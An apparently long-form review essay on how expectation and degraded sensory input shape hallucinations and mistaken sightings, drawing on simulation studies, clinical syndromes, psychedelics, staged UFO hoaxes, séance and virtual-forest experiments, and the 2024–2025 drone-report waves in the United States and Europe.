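In most of these studies, "strong prior" could refer to several mechanisms. But *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* simulated listeners who had to decide whether a sound was present, altered one part of the simulation at a time, and checked whether the listeners began to behave like people who hallucinate. To pass, a change had to make the listeners more inclined to report a sound and more confident in their false alarms. It also had to be something that excess dopamine could plausibly cause.

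| Change to the simulated listener | Readier to report a sound | More confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier hearing | No | Yes |
| Faster learning | No | Yes |
| Slower learning | No | No |
| Expects sounds from the start and learns slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Expects rewards for "yes" from the start and learns slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Learns more from hearing a sound than from silence | Yes | Yes |
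| Learns more from getting a reward than from missing one | No | Yes |
| Learns faster when a sound brings a reward | Yes | Yes |

Slow learning, the researchers' version of a strong prior, failed on both counts. A listener who starts with no bias and learns slowly has no false expectation to hold on to. Suppose the noise on a silent trial gives 35 per cent support for a sound. A listener who thinks sound and silence equally likely will put the chance of a sound at 35 per cent and say "no". One who starts out expecting sounds 70 per cent of the time will put it at about 56 per cent and say "yes". If that listener also learns slowly, the expectation will persist.

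So the strong-prior theory is still tenable in a more specific form, in which people come to the laboratory already expecting to hear something and are slow to give up that expectation. The researchers cite evidence that people who hear voices without being ill are better at detecting speech in distorted recordings, even with no earlier exposure to such speech. This form of the theory also fits the noisy-speech study, in which hallucination-prone people were more likely to report words that weren't there.

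But the simulations also fit other explanations. Four of the changes passed, and one of them is expecting a reward for saying "yes", which need not affect what the listener hears. The standard tasks can't be used to distinguish between the four, because they rarely vary the chance of a sound separately from the reward for reporting one. The researchers have designed a task that varies the two separately.

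### Sensory loss and compensation

Priors can also gain influence because the sensory signal has deteriorated. Vin, Galbraith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* that in several illnesses the brain compensates for poor sensory information by relying more on priors. If so, the type of hallucination should depend on where the signal is damaged.

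Charles Bonnet syndrome is the clearest case, because the damage is in the eyes or the visual pathway. Estimates of how many people with vision loss develop it range from 10 to 38 per cent. People with the syndrome see patterns, faces, figures, animals or buildings, usually for seconds or minutes. The images are often sharp even though real objects look blurred. The hallucinations rarely involve sound or touch, and most people know they aren't real. Vin and colleagues suggest that people keep this insight because the brain regions that distinguish internal from external events are undamaged.

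Lewy body dementia affects the brain more widely. Clumps of a protein called alpha-synuclein build up in the brain, and patients have particular trouble with spatial vision and planning. Up to 90 per cent have visual hallucinations, most often of small animals or people, including dead relatives. Some also sense a presence nearby or something passing at the edge of vision. Patients usually know at first that these experiences aren't real, but many lose that insight as the disease progresses. About half develop delusions, typically two or three years into the illness.

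Vin and colleagues concentrated on Lewy body dementia because hallucinations appear early in the disease. Parkinson's disease involves the same protein and can cause similar hallucinations, but they usually begin later and the drugs that treat the disease can contribute to them, which makes their cause harder to trace.

The compensation account explains why damage confined to vision produces hallucinations confined to vision, and why they often stop when surgeons remove a cataract. It is less able to explain why most people who lose their sight do not hallucinate. Part of the reason may be that a weak signal makes people rely on their prior, and this prior may be that nothing is there. This is why noisier hearing alone did not make listeners in the simulations more likely to report a sound. Vin and colleagues suggest that people with Charles Bonnet syndrome might fail to increase acetylcholine,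 a chemical messenger that seems to give sensory signals more weight. Direct evidence for this is thin. In a study of two patients, a drug that boosts acetylcholine, given with a supplement, reduced hallucinations.

There is stronger evidence that the visual cortex is overactive. In a placebo-controlled trial with 16 patients, researchers applied a weak current to the scalp to calm this region, and hallucinations became less frequent. Patients whose visual cortex was more excitable beforehand reported more benefit. But an overactive visual cortex could send false signals to higher areas, in which case the hallucination would start as bad evidence rather than as an expectation. Vin and colleagues accept that this could explain hallucinations of simple patterns, but they think that hallucinations of faces and figures probably also need predictions from higher areas.

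Closing the eyes often makes the hallucinations fade, which seems odd if poor input causes them. One explanation is that the brain treats closed eyes as reliable evidence that there is nothing to see. Suppose the expected strength of an image is 10, with a precision of 1. If failing eyes send a signal of 0 with a precision of 0.25, the estimate is 8. If closed eyes send the same signal with a precision of 9, the estimate is 1. But sensory deprivation also causes hallucinations, and explaining those requires assuming that the brain treats the lack of input as unreliable. Unless researchers can measure precision independently, they can explain either result after the fact.

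### Psychedelics and relaxed priors

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin seem to pose a more direct problem. Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston have proposed that these drugs relax high-level priors, which gives lower-level signals more influence on perception. In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) contrast this view with the usual explanation of hallucinations in Parkinson's disease, in which overly strong predictions override sensory input.

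A relaxed prior can cause a false percept by failing to suppress noise. Suppose someone looks at a wall with a high-level prior that walls don't move. The prior predicts a movement of 0 with a precision of 8, while random activity in the visual system indicates a movement of 5 with a precision of 2. The estimate, which is the average of the two weighted by precision, is 1, and the person may not notice it. If a drug reduces the prior's precision to 0.5, the estimate rises to 4 and the wall seems to ripple. The proposal that people hear their own inner speech as a voice because their priors are weak relies on the same arithmetic.

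Strong and relaxed priors can both distort perception, but a strong prior can add an object that nothing in the scene suggests, while a relaxed prior should exaggerate what is already there, making a texture seem to move or a stain look like a face. Many psychedelic effects are of this second kind and would count as illusions, because they misrepresent something present. Suzuki and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether moderate doses of psilocybin often cause true hallucinations.

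The effects of high doses are harder to explain this way. People sometimes describe seeing cities, landscapes and human figures, and random low-level activity is unlikely to produce a city unless some expectation organises it. Relaxing the highest priors might leave those at middle levels unchecked, but then strong priors would again be part of the explanation. According to the theory of circular inference, some psychedelic experiences come from expectations that the brain counts more than once, which is nearly the opposite of relaxing them.

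### How the hallucinations look

Suzuki and colleagues compared hallucinations with different causes by how lifelike they are, whether they develop from something in view, and how complex they are.

| Cause | Lifelike | Grow out of the scene | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia | Usually | Rarely | Mostly people and animals |
| Charles Bonnet syndrome | Usually | Rarely | Patterns more often than objects |
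| Psychedelics | Less often | Often | Patterns, and whole scenes at higher doses |

They then reproduced these differences with artificial neural networks. One network had learned to recognise objects in photographs, using units that respond to features of a picture. The researchers kept the network fixed and changed the picture step by step to make chosen units respond more strongly.

To imitate a strong prediction, the researchers chose a unit in advance, whatever the picture showed. If the unit responds to dogs, for example, a dog gradually appears even in a photograph of an empty room. To imitate psychedelics, they strengthened all the units in a layer that were already activated by the picture, so the result was based on the scene. Working on a lower layer of the network produced patterns, and working on the highest produced objects. For the neurological disorders and Charles Bonnet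 syndrome, they added a second network, which had learned what natural images look like, to keep the results realistic. They left it out for psychedelics.

The researchers showed the images to patients and to people who had recently taken psychedelics. Both groups rated the images designed for them as representative of what they had seen, and their descriptions confirmed the differences in the table. But the researchers had chosen the settings to match such descriptions, so the resemblance is weak evidence about the cause. They also say that their settings don't correspond directly to what goes wrong in the brain.

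The pictures also don't show whether a prior is strong or a signal is weak. The researchers used the same settings for the complex hallucinations of Parkinson's disease and Charles Bonnet syndrome, although the first begins with disease in the brain and the second usually with damage to the eyes.

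## Sightings whose cause is known

For a few strange sightings, researchers can compare what witnesses described with what was there, because somebody staged the event or later identified the object. They can't do this with a patient's hallucination, because nobody else can see it.

### A purple light at Warminster

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, UFO enthusiasts regularly gathered at night on Cradle Hill, near Warminster in the south-west of England. One night in March 1970 they saw a purple light, which came from a lamp on the ground on the opposite hill. The British physicist David Simpson and other members of a small UFO society had put it there to test how well investigators would handle a sighting. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *The UFO that wasn't*, about 30 witnesses said that a flying saucer had appeared in the night sky with a burst of purple light.

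*An Account of Experimental UFO Hoaxing* (Simpson and Raine, 2001) describes the rest of the staging. A colleague pretended to photograph the light, a fake UFO detector sounded, and the group gave the film to a stranger who agreed to have it developed. The hoaxers had already exposed the film to show flying objects much stranger than the purple light. The pictures contained inconsistencies that a competent investigator should have noticed, but experienced investigators repeatedly declared the pictures genuine. *Experimental Hoaxing* (2012), a review of Simpson's later monograph, adds that the magazine *Flying Saucer Review* put the photograph on its front page. Much of the false detail therefore came from the hoaxers, and the people it misled most were interpreting a photograph.

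Witnesses added more details of their own in two balloon hoaxes. In June 1969 the group released a helium-filled plastic bag carrying six torch bulbs, which looked like a single light from a distance. A second balloon drifted closer to Cradle Hill, and watchers generally rated it the best sighting ever there. They described a metallic object with portholes, as bright as a searchlight, and some claimed telepathic contact with it. When one of the hoaxers revealed the hoax, most people rejected the explanation because the objects had supposedly changed direction against the wind.

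In 1972, when the BBC was filming on the hill, the group released two smaller balloons, each with one bulb and a photographic flashbulb on a timer. The watchers signalled to the lights with torches and motorcycle headlamps. When the flashbulbs went off, the watchers took the flashes as replies. They had seen the flashes correctly and were wrong only about the cause, an understandable mistake because the flashes came after their signals.

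The watchers may really have experienced the changes of direction. A small light in a dark sky can seem to move when it is still, an illusion called autokinesis, which can also affect people with no interest in UFOs. The portholes are harder to explain. Someone may have seen them, assumed them, or picked them up in conversation, since the watchers stood together and discussed the sighting for weeks. Simpson and Raine don't say how many people described portholes, and they had no comparison group of people who saw the balloons without hoping for a UFO.

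The group's earlier mistake is better evidence, because they had photographs to check it against. Before any of the hoaxes, four members spent a second freezing night watching the sky from Chantry Hill in Sussex. They saw up to six lights dancing about, drifting upwards and changing colour. They expected to find up to six tracks on each of their long-exposure photographs, but the photographs showed no more than two, a fraction of a degree above the horizon. A week later, in clearer weather, they saw car headlights in the same place, on a distant hill.

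The watchers developed the film within hours, so their memories had little time to change, and they had no reason to invent lights that the film would disprove. The error probably occurred while they were watching. The headlights may have looked to them like six coloured lights, or they may have misinterpreted a confusing scene. Unsteady air near the horizon can also make a distant light shimmer and change colour, so expectation need not have supplied everything they saw.

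On another night, three members looked through trees and saw a tall silhouette with a red glow at its base, and thought a machine had landed. Their flashbulb lit up a sand-washing machine in a quarry, next to a workman's caravan with red curtains. The silhouette and the glow were real, and only the members' interpretation was wrong.

### The re-entry of Zond IV

On the evening of 3 March 1968, hundreds of people between Kentucky and Pennsylvania saw a slow procession of fiery objects with golden-orange tails. They were watching the Soviet spacecraft Zond IV, or its rocket booster, break up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The astronomer William Hartmann analysed the sightings for the Condon Report, the University of Colorado's study of UFOs for the US Air Force. The Air Force file held 78 reports, about 30 of them detailed.

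In *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, Hartmann judged that about a quarter of the reports pointed clearly to a re-entry, another quarter were misleading, and the rest were too vague to help. He also counted particular claims in the detailed reports.

| Claim | Reports, out of about 30 |
|---|---|
| No sound | 20 |
| Objects flying in "formation" | 17 |
| Less than 20 miles (32 km) away or high | 13 |
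| Possibly a meteor or a re-entry | 12 |
| Straight, steady motion | 12 |
| Rocket, cigar or saucer shape | 7 |
| Curved path or change of direction | 6 |
| Windows | 3 |
| A noise | 1 |

About one in ten detailed reports described a craft with windows. The proportion was similar in another count, where two of 17 witnesses who completed Air Force forms or gave very full accounts described windows.

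Hartmann used the term "airship effect" for the tendency to join separate lights into a single large object. One witness described a fuselage of flat, riveted-looking sheets, with square windows lit from inside. Another saw the same arrangement of lights but nothing between them, and said that connecting lines would have made it look like an enormous B-52 bomber.

Misjudging distance can make a craft seem much more plausible. If two lights 5 degrees apart are 160 kilometres away, the gap between them is about 14 kilometres, far too wide for any aircraft. If a witness assumes they are 300 metres away, the same view implies a gap of only about 26 metres, roughly the length of a small airliner. The witnesses to Zond IV agreed fairly well about angular size, which they could see directly, but their estimates of true size, distance and speed were typically wrong by more than a factor of ten. Hartmann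 thought that familiarity with aeroplanes had influenced these estimates. Any unfamiliar light at night, including those in the 2024 drone reports in the United States, is ambiguous in the same way.

These errors fit the idea that expectation fills in whatever the signal leaves open. Hartmann distinguished between the percept, the witness's interpretation of it (the "conception") and the report, and he attributed the windows mainly to conception. His explanation is plausible for a word such as "formation", which a witness could use for any fixed pattern of lights. It is less certain for rivets and square windows, because we can't tell from the written reports whether the witness saw them or imagined them afterwards and remembered them as part of the scene.

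The proportions are also uncertain, because excited people were more likely to write. The two longest unsolicited reports described a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows, whereas people who recognised a re-entry wrote briefly, and some gave an account only when asked. If none of the less detailed reports mentioned windows, about 4 per cent of the reports in the whole file did. The share may have been even lower among the hundreds of people who saw the debris.

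Hartmann had seen a similar event himself in September 1967, when fragments of a Titan rocket burned up over Arizona. He asked for reports through a local newspaper, and fifteen people telephoned. Again, about a quarter of the accounts were accurate and a quarter were seriously misleading. The most misleading came from an articulate woman who seemed an astute observer but placed the object in front of mountains a few miles away. Another caller said it was "like a fat airplane" with a big window.

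Older reports suggest that the craft people describe depends on what they have heard of. In February 1913, decades before anyone spoke of flying saucers, a series of brilliant meteors crossed Canada and the north-eastern United States. An astronomer published accounts from nearly 150 witnesses, some of whom described an airship or an aeroplane with lights along its sides. One man at first took the meteor for an aeroplane with its headlights on, but realised what it was after about a minute. His expectation had shaped his first interpretation, but it didn't prevent him from correcting it as he kept watching.

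### A table that stayed still

Wiseman, Greening and Smith (2003) staged séances in which an actor suggested that a table was levitating, as reported in *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room*. The table never moved, but about a third of the participants later reported that it had moved. Believers in the paranormal were more likely to report this than disbelievers. According to *Are Spooky Things All in the Mind?*, the table had luminous edges, an infrared film confirmed that it had stayed still, and the organisers had said it was not a real séance. Even so, about a fifth of the participants in the experiments thought they had witnessed genuine paranormal phenomena.

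In a second experiment, Wiseman and colleagues found that believers were again more suggestible than disbelievers, but only when the suggestion fitted their belief. When the actor said that an object had not moved, although a trick had moved it, believers were no more likely than disbelievers to agree. This is evidence that believers do not simply accept whatever they hear. It is compatible with expectation affecting what people saw, how they interpreted it or how they remembered it.

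A luminous edge in a dark room can seem to drift when it is still, an illusion called autokinesis, and the actor's words could have led people to take a slight drift for levitation. To measure how much the suggestion added, an experimenter would need to know how many people report movement without it.

Memory is another possible explanation, because participants answered after the séance. In a fake séance that Theodore Besterman described in 1932, sitters failed to report major disturbances, including the experimenter leaving the room. Some also experienced illusory movements of objects, so a single séance can produce both omissions and illusions. *The Psychology of the Seance, From Experiment to Drama* (Wiseman, Jeffreys and colleagues, 1999) describes three earlier séances, each for 25 people, that also tested the reliability of testimony. Asking people to signal any movement as it happened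 would reduce the role of memory, though some might still signal because the actor had told them what to expect.

The figure of one third may not apply to other audiences either. Wiseman and colleagues ran these experiments with the help of conventions held by Fortean Times, a magazine about strange phenomena, and people who attend such events may be unusually interested in séances.

### A forest with nobody in it

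The table was at least a real object. In a virtual forest, experimenters can ask people to look for beings that don't exist.

Andersen (2017), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, proposed that people mistakenly detect other beings when they have reason to expect one and the sensory evidence is unreliable. Many researchers had argued instead that evolution made people too ready to detect beings, because mistaking a boulder for a bear is less dangerous than the reverse. On Andersen's account, expectation affects the perception of inanimate objects in the same way. Someone who bumps into something in the dark will probably experience it as a snake in a snake pit and as a stone in a quarry.

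Andersen and colleagues tested the theory in 2019 by asking volunteers to explore a virtual forest and detect the beings that supposedly lived there, though it contained none. According to *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection* (Szymanek, Homan and colleagues, 2024), one group was told that there were many beings and that they had a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one. The other group was told the opposite, with a 5 per cent chance. Everyone explored the forest once in clear weather and once in thick mist. People reported significantly more beings when they expected them and when it was misty, but expectation had a much larger effect.

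The small effect of mist is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. If poor visibility makes people rely on what they expect, mist should increase false detections among those who expect beings and reduce them among those who don't. Combining the two groups would then hide part of the effect.

The experiment shows that expectation changed what people reported, but not that anyone saw a figure. People who thought a being was almost certainly present may have counted more of the doubtful sounds.

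Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, asked people what had prompted their reports. The 199 participants spent five minutes in a dark, foggy virtual forest after hearing that its inhabitants were either hostile or neutral. About 65 per cent pressed the report button at least once. Those who expected hostile beings pressed it 4.9 times on average and the others 3.1 times, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

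Most of the experiences involved sounds. The researchers counted 161 of these and 57 involving sight, many of them silhouettes or shadows in the mist. Someone reported seeing a being or figure in only three cases. The forest had no inhabitants, but it had background noise, trees, rocks and the sound of the participant's own footsteps, which some people mistook for somebody else's. Expectation also seems to have affected what people imagined. Some in the hostile group described predatory animals or Slenderman, a faceless figure from internet horror stories, while people in the neutral group mentioned forest fairies and shy creatures.

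Forty-six people regretted a press, some because they had realised that a shape was a tree or that a sound was their own. Another 19 regretted not pressing, mostly because they had heard or felt something but thought they should press only if they saw a being. The number of presses therefore depended partly on how people understood the instructions. Unlike the reports at the séance, it was unrelated to belief in the supernatural, although few participants held such beliefs. Dolan (2020), in *VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly ...*, describes another virtual-reality study in which stronger belief in supernatural agents did not make false detections more likely.

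Later experiments mixed real signals with empty trials so researchers could measure sensitivity and criterion. In the voice experiment by Szymanek and colleagues, half the recordings contained a voice, but the researchers told participants that 75 or 25 per cent did. This shifted the participants' criterion, especially in noise.

*I see moving people* used the same false odds with 74 people who watched moving dots that sometimes traced a person walking. The groups' criteria differed by 0.79 standard deviations with the least noise and 1.55 with the most. More noise also made people miss more walkers, which is evidence against a general tendency to see living things in ambiguous scenes. The odds had little effect on the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study, so a wish to please the experimenter is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers concede that people may have relied on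 the stated odds when they could hardly see anything. A shift in criterion also can't show whether the dots looked different.

### Embellishment and invention

Witnesses in these cases embellished real stimuli much more often than they reported something with no apparent stimulus. In the cases with usable counts, between a quarter and a third of the reports contained a serious error about a real thing. Reports with no apparent stimulus were rare. One witness to Zond IV heard a noise like tin hurtling through the air, one report from 1913 included a shower of stones that appears in no other account, and one person in the foggy virtual forest felt a touch. Even the three figures that people saw in that forest may have been trees or mist that they misperceived.

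However, the method favours this result. Hoaxes and falling spacecraft give witnesses something real to see, so nearly all reports of them will be embellishments at most. If someone hallucinates an object in an empty sky, investigators have no balloon or satellite to match it with, and the case stays unexplained. According to a 1980 review in Skeptical Inquirer, the UFO investigator Allan Hendry found ordinary causes for all but 8.6 per cent (about 112) of 1,307 reports. Some of the unexplained reports could have been hallucinations. But Simpson and Raine cite Hendry's finding that they had the same mix of characteristics as the explained ones, which would be unlikely if many of them were hallucinations.

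An embellishment doesn't always come from expectation either. While working on the Colorado study, Hartmann looked out of an airliner and saw a grey, blurred disc fly smoothly past in the distance. Unsettled, he began taking notes. When he looked up again, he saw an ordinary airliner, which also turned into a grey disc as his own plane banked, because he was now seeing it through the exhaust of a jet engine under the wing. If his plane hadn't banked, someone could easily have concluded that he saw a flying saucer because he had been thinking about UFOs for his work.

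## The 2024 drone reports in the United States

In the last weeks of 2024, people in the north-eastern United States reported thousands of drones in the night sky. Investigators traced only a few of these reports to particular aircraft. Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025) nevertheless argued that predictive processing explains the wave of reports, because the theory accounts for how healthy, honest people can misperceive ordinary lights.

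The wave began in New Jersey on 18 November, when several people reported unidentified drones near power stations and other important sites. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024), the FBI opened an investigation two days later. On 3 December it set up a tip line because calls about drones were overloading the emergency lines. By 14 December the tip line had received about 5,000 tips, of which investigators considered fewer than 100 worth pursuing. Stewart International Airport in New York State closed its runways for about an hour on the night of 13 December because of reported drones, according to Fortune (2024).

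### What officials found

The FBI found that the reports were densest along the approach paths to Newark, JFK and LaGuardia airports, and concluded that people had often mistaken crewed aircraft for drones. No electronic detection had confirmed the visual reports, and very few came from pilots.

Officials were sure that some drones were flying, since Americans have registered nearly a million. They also considered sightings over two military sites, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle, to be confirmed. Trained security staff made these sightings, but the evidence was "all visual" and nobody had found the operators. WOKV reports that four federal agencies later attributed the sightings to a mixture of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

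Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes slides in which the Transportation Security Administration matched some reports to flight records. On 26 November, firefighters warned a medical helicopter not to land because they thought they saw three drones. According to the slides, these were three commercial aircraft approaching a nearby airfield, which seemed to hover in formation because they were flying straight towards the observers. The agency also identified a reported drone spraying grey mist as a small propeller plane with condensation trailing from its wing tips.

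Geometry alone can make an aeroplane seem to hover. An aircraft flying level towards an observer at a height of 600 metres and 70 metres per second takes nearly a minute to get from 10 kilometres away to 6, and rises only about 2 degrees in the sky during that time. Someone who reports a hovering light has described the light's position in the sky accurately, whatever they expected to see.

In January 2025 the new administration's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised the large numbers of drones over New Jersey "for research and various other reasons", and that many others belonged to hobbyists (Bloomberg Government, *White House Says There’s No Problem With Drones Over New Jersey*, 2025). She added that curiosity had made the situation worse (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Drones over New Jersey were ‘not the enemy,’ Trump’s press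 secretary says*, 2025). She did not immediately give any details of the research, and her account is hard to reconcile with the FBI's statement six weeks earlier that it had found no evidence of large-scale drone activity.

A later claim of responsibility is even weaker. Fox News reports that an employee of an unnamed contractor told an army conference in August 2025 that the scare "was us", but the story comes from one audience member, who spoke to the New York Post. UAS Vision's *Private Contractor Takes Credit for Last Year’s New Jersey UFO Scare* identifies the aircraft as the BlackFly, a single-seat electric aircraft that the public had been able to see for several years. Even if the claim is true, a few such aircraft could account for only a small share of 5,000 tips.

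### The predictive-processing explanation

Frohlich and colleagues first point out that a light in the sky provides little information. From the ground, objects at very different distances can all look like points, which they call the principle of skyborne impoverishment. A drone 200 metres away moving at 10 metres per second crosses the sky at the same rate as an airliner 4 kilometres away moving at 200 metres per second, and an empty sky has nothing nearby to show the scale. The light therefore fits many priors, and a wrong prior produces little prediction error to correct it.

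Frohlich and colleagues also suggest that people feel compelled to find meaning in the sky, which might explain why so many cultures have placed heaven there and why astrology has lasted. They think city dwellers lack good priors for planets and distant aircraft. If an expert later tells a witness that the light was Jupiter, the correction may not change the prior that shaped what the witness saw. They recommend teaching astronomy so that people form more accurate priors.

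In Gary C's thread *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings* on the investigators' forum Metabunk, one member objected that the paper contains no evidence or statistics and is really an opinion piece. Another reply pointed out that the paper describes itself as an editorial. The paper reports no perceptual data, so each step of its argument has to rest on other evidence.

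The point about scale is correct, but it explains only how a false belief survives, not where it comes from. If a light is equally likely to look the way it does whether it is a drone or an aeroplane, Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. Suppose a woman assumes that 1 in 100 lights over her house is a drone. An ambiguous light gives her no reason to change that figure, so she takes it for an aeroplane. If the news has raised her figure to 60 in 100, she takes the same light for a drone. Her prior doesn't have to be strong, because the light is not evidence against it.

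The signal is sometimes clearer. A planet stays in almost the same place for many minutes, while an aeroplane makes noise and usually carries coloured lights in a standard arrangement. A witness who mistook either for a drone could use these details to correct the mistake, but only if they knew how a drone would differ.

The feeling that the sky is meaningful can't explain the timing of the reports. People presumably felt it just as much in October 2024, when New Jersey had no wave of reports.

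The claim about city dwellers is plausible for planets but doubtful for aircraft. People under the approach paths to three major airports have aeroplanes overhead every night, though they may seldom pay attention to them. Some of the reports also came from people who watch aircraft for a living. In one of the police records collected in The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones*, control tower staff at Essex County Airport said they could see four drones above the airport. Either the drones were real or experience with aircraft gives less protection than the theory implies. Researchers could test the recommendation to teach astronomy by training half of a group of volunteers to recognise planets and aircraft, then showing everyone the same night sky. If the trained half made just as many mistakes, that would count against the idea that missing priors cause them.

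Resistance to correction would point to an effect on perception only if a witness accepted that the light was an aeroplane and still saw something that looked like a drone, as people do with the hollow mask. Many witnesses didn't accept the official explanation. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey told reporters that some people would not believe his reassurances because public distrust was so high. Frohlich and colleagues also briefly discuss distrust of scientific institutions, but distrust can preserve a belief without affecting perception. At Essex County Airport, the tower staff couldn't find the objects on radar and concluded that the drones must be jamming it. They had explained away evidence against the drones, but this reasoning doesn't show how the lights looked to them.

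### What the police saw

A witness who calls Jupiter a drone may simply have misidentified what they saw. The police records are useful because some officers described the objects in detail.

On 26 November an officer counted about ten craft following the same highway in 20 minutes. The officer described them as triangular, with flashing red and white lights and steady red and green lights on the wing tips. Aeroplanes also carry flashing lights and steady red and green wing-tip lights. The description fits a stream of aeroplanes, except that the officer estimated their height at only 200 to 400 feet (60 to 120 metres). If they were aeroplanes, the officer saw the lights accurately but misjudged the distance.

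Misjudging an object's distance can make its size, speed and sound all seem strange. On 12 December an officer near Atlantic City's airport saw a slow object the size of a small car pass overhead at about 1,000 feet (300 metres), without the sound of an aeroplane or helicopter. The records don't identify it. An airliner 35 metres across, flying at a height of about 2.3 kilometres, would look as wide as a 4.5-metre car at 300 metres. If the airliner were flying at 430 kilometres per hour, an observer who thought it was at 300 metres would judge its speed to be about 55 kilometres per hour. It would also sound much quieter than an airliner at 300 metres.

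A wrong distance doesn't explain every report. The same evening, an officer in Lakewood described a dark metal frame with long beams leading to four or more propellers. The officer may have described a real drone accurately, or may have embellished the sight, as some witnesses did when they gave Zond IV windows. There is no way to tell which without a picture of the object.

The records show that on 19 November the police chief in Watchung told his officers that the drones were far bigger than hobby models and might be "military grade". Another message that afternoon warned that they could be carrying explosives. Such warnings might lead officers to expect large drones and so to see a distant light as a large machine. They would also make officers look up more often, record lights they would normally ignore and call those lights drones.

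### Simpler explanations

Several explanations don't require any change in what people saw. Each makes at least one prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| People don't know what is overhead | Most mistakes disappear when witnesses check a flight tracker or star chart |
| More people are looking up | Reports of correctly identified planets, satellites and meteors increase too |
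| News coverage tells people what to call the lights | Reports follow the coverage from place to place, even where nothing in the sky has changed |
| More drones are flying | Radar and radio receivers detect more drones |
| Expectation changes the percept | People who expect drones see the same light as closer or differently shaped, even on tests that its name can't influence |

Ignorance probably explains many individual mistakes but not the sudden increase in reports, because people knew no more about aircraft in October than in December. News coverage fits the timing better. Reason magazine traces the panic to the public appeal for information that the FBI and state police made on 3 December. The area it covered includes Donald Trump's golf club, and the media began to report the flights as if they were aimed at the president-elect. But the tip line opened on the same day, so the 5,000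 tips came partly because people now had somewhere to send them. The first reports, in November, came before the appeal and need another explanation, perhaps a few real drones.

There may also have been more drones to see. A former head of the Pentagon office that investigates UFO reports wrote in Scientific American that the FAA had changed its rules in September 2023 to allow drones to fly at night with lights, and that this probably contributed to the sightings. The search also added some drones. On 3 December police in Chatham launched one to look for the others, and the next day a lieutenant in Readington proposed doing the same.

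The match between reports and approach paths is good evidence that many of the reported drones were aeroplanes. But the number of reports also depends on where people live and how likely they are to report what they see. The approach paths to these airports cross densely populated areas, so population could explain part of the match. A better test would compare reports per resident in similar towns on and off the paths.

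None of this rules out an effect on perception. To find one, researchers would have to reach witnesses while the light was still visible and ask them to match its size and brightness on a screen before anyone discussed what it was. They may have another chance, because there are new reports from Morris County, where the first wave began. *Are New Jersey's Mysterious Drones Really Back?* (Drachman, 2026) describes one resident who claims to see two to ten drones on an average evening, and others online who say some of them are just planes and helicopters.

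### Drone alarms at European airports

Europe had a similar wave of reports in 2025. The Dutch newspaper Trouw examined about 60 incidents in 11 countries between August and November, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Four involved confirmed Russian drones, which NATO aircraft had shot down or investigators had identified from debris. In 40 cases, no picture, radar track or debris confirmed that there had been a drone. Trouw's map also shows three hobby or tourist drones and 11 objects that weren't drones, so about three in five of the 18 explained cases didn't involve a drone. The proportion could be very different among the other 40, since drones that crash are easier to confirm than drones that fly away.

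Other counts don't distinguish reported sightings from actual drones. INTERPOL's *Defending against drones in the air and at sea* describes more than 60 European reports from September to November as sightings of "unauthorised drones". Euronews (2025) reports that German air traffic controllers had recorded 192 drone-related disturbances at airports by November 2025, up from 141 in all of 2024. More drones or greater vigilance could have caused this increase.

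The best-known alarm closed Copenhagen Airport on 22 September. Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* reports that police first blamed "a capable actor", who they said was flying two or three drones and turning their lights on and off to show off. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that after nine months of investigation, police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there. By then, eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had finished investigating September's drone reports, and none of the eight could establish that illegal drones had been present, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026).

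The Danish armed forces nevertheless concluded, from technical information and soldiers' reports, that drones had flown over military sites several times that month. Soldiers are trained observers, but they had strong reasons to expect drones. At the Borris military camp, soldiers fired 43 rounds at what their commanders say was a drone. *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, another Metabunk thread, relays a Danish television report that casts doubt on this. The commanders put the shooting at 20:20, but people in the nearby town were already writing to one another at 20:09 that soldiers had fired at a plane, three minutes after a Norwegian passenger plane flew over. If the soldiers shot at that plane, they may have seen its lights accurately and drawn the wrong conclusion, or it may have looked to them like a small drone close by.

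## The spinning sun at Fátima and Medjugorje

In 1917, a crowd at Fátima, in central Portugal, reported strange changes in the sun. Three children there had said since May that the Virgin Mary appeared to them on the 13th of each month. They also said she would perform a great miracle on 13 October, and about 70,000 people came to see it.

Scott Alexander, a Californian psychiatrist and blogger, examined the Fátima witnesses' accounts in *The Fatima Sun Miracle*, an essay published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2025. He believes about 150 accounts survive, and he traced about 60 of them to reliable sources. Together, they describe the rain stopping around midday and the clouds parting to reveal a pale disc that people could look at without pain. The disc seemed to spin like a firework wheel, tinted the crowd and the landscape one colour after another, and appeared to fall towards the earth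 three times. All this took about ten minutes.

Few of the accounts contain every element, and they disagree about the colours. One man saw the people around him turn red and then gold, but did not see the sun rotate. Another knew that others had mentioned yellow, green, blue and purple rays, but he noticed only yellow. Two witnesses clearly said they saw nothing unusual, and about three others gave ambiguous accounts. One of the two could look at the sun, and hearing everyone shout about signs in the sky agitated her terribly, but she saw none.

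Alexander guesses that 90 to 95 per cent of the crowd saw the effect. A Church inquiry asked people who had seen nothing to come forward, and anticlerical newspapers would readily have printed their stories. But nobody surveyed a random sample of the crowd, so the true figure could be lower.

### Later crowds

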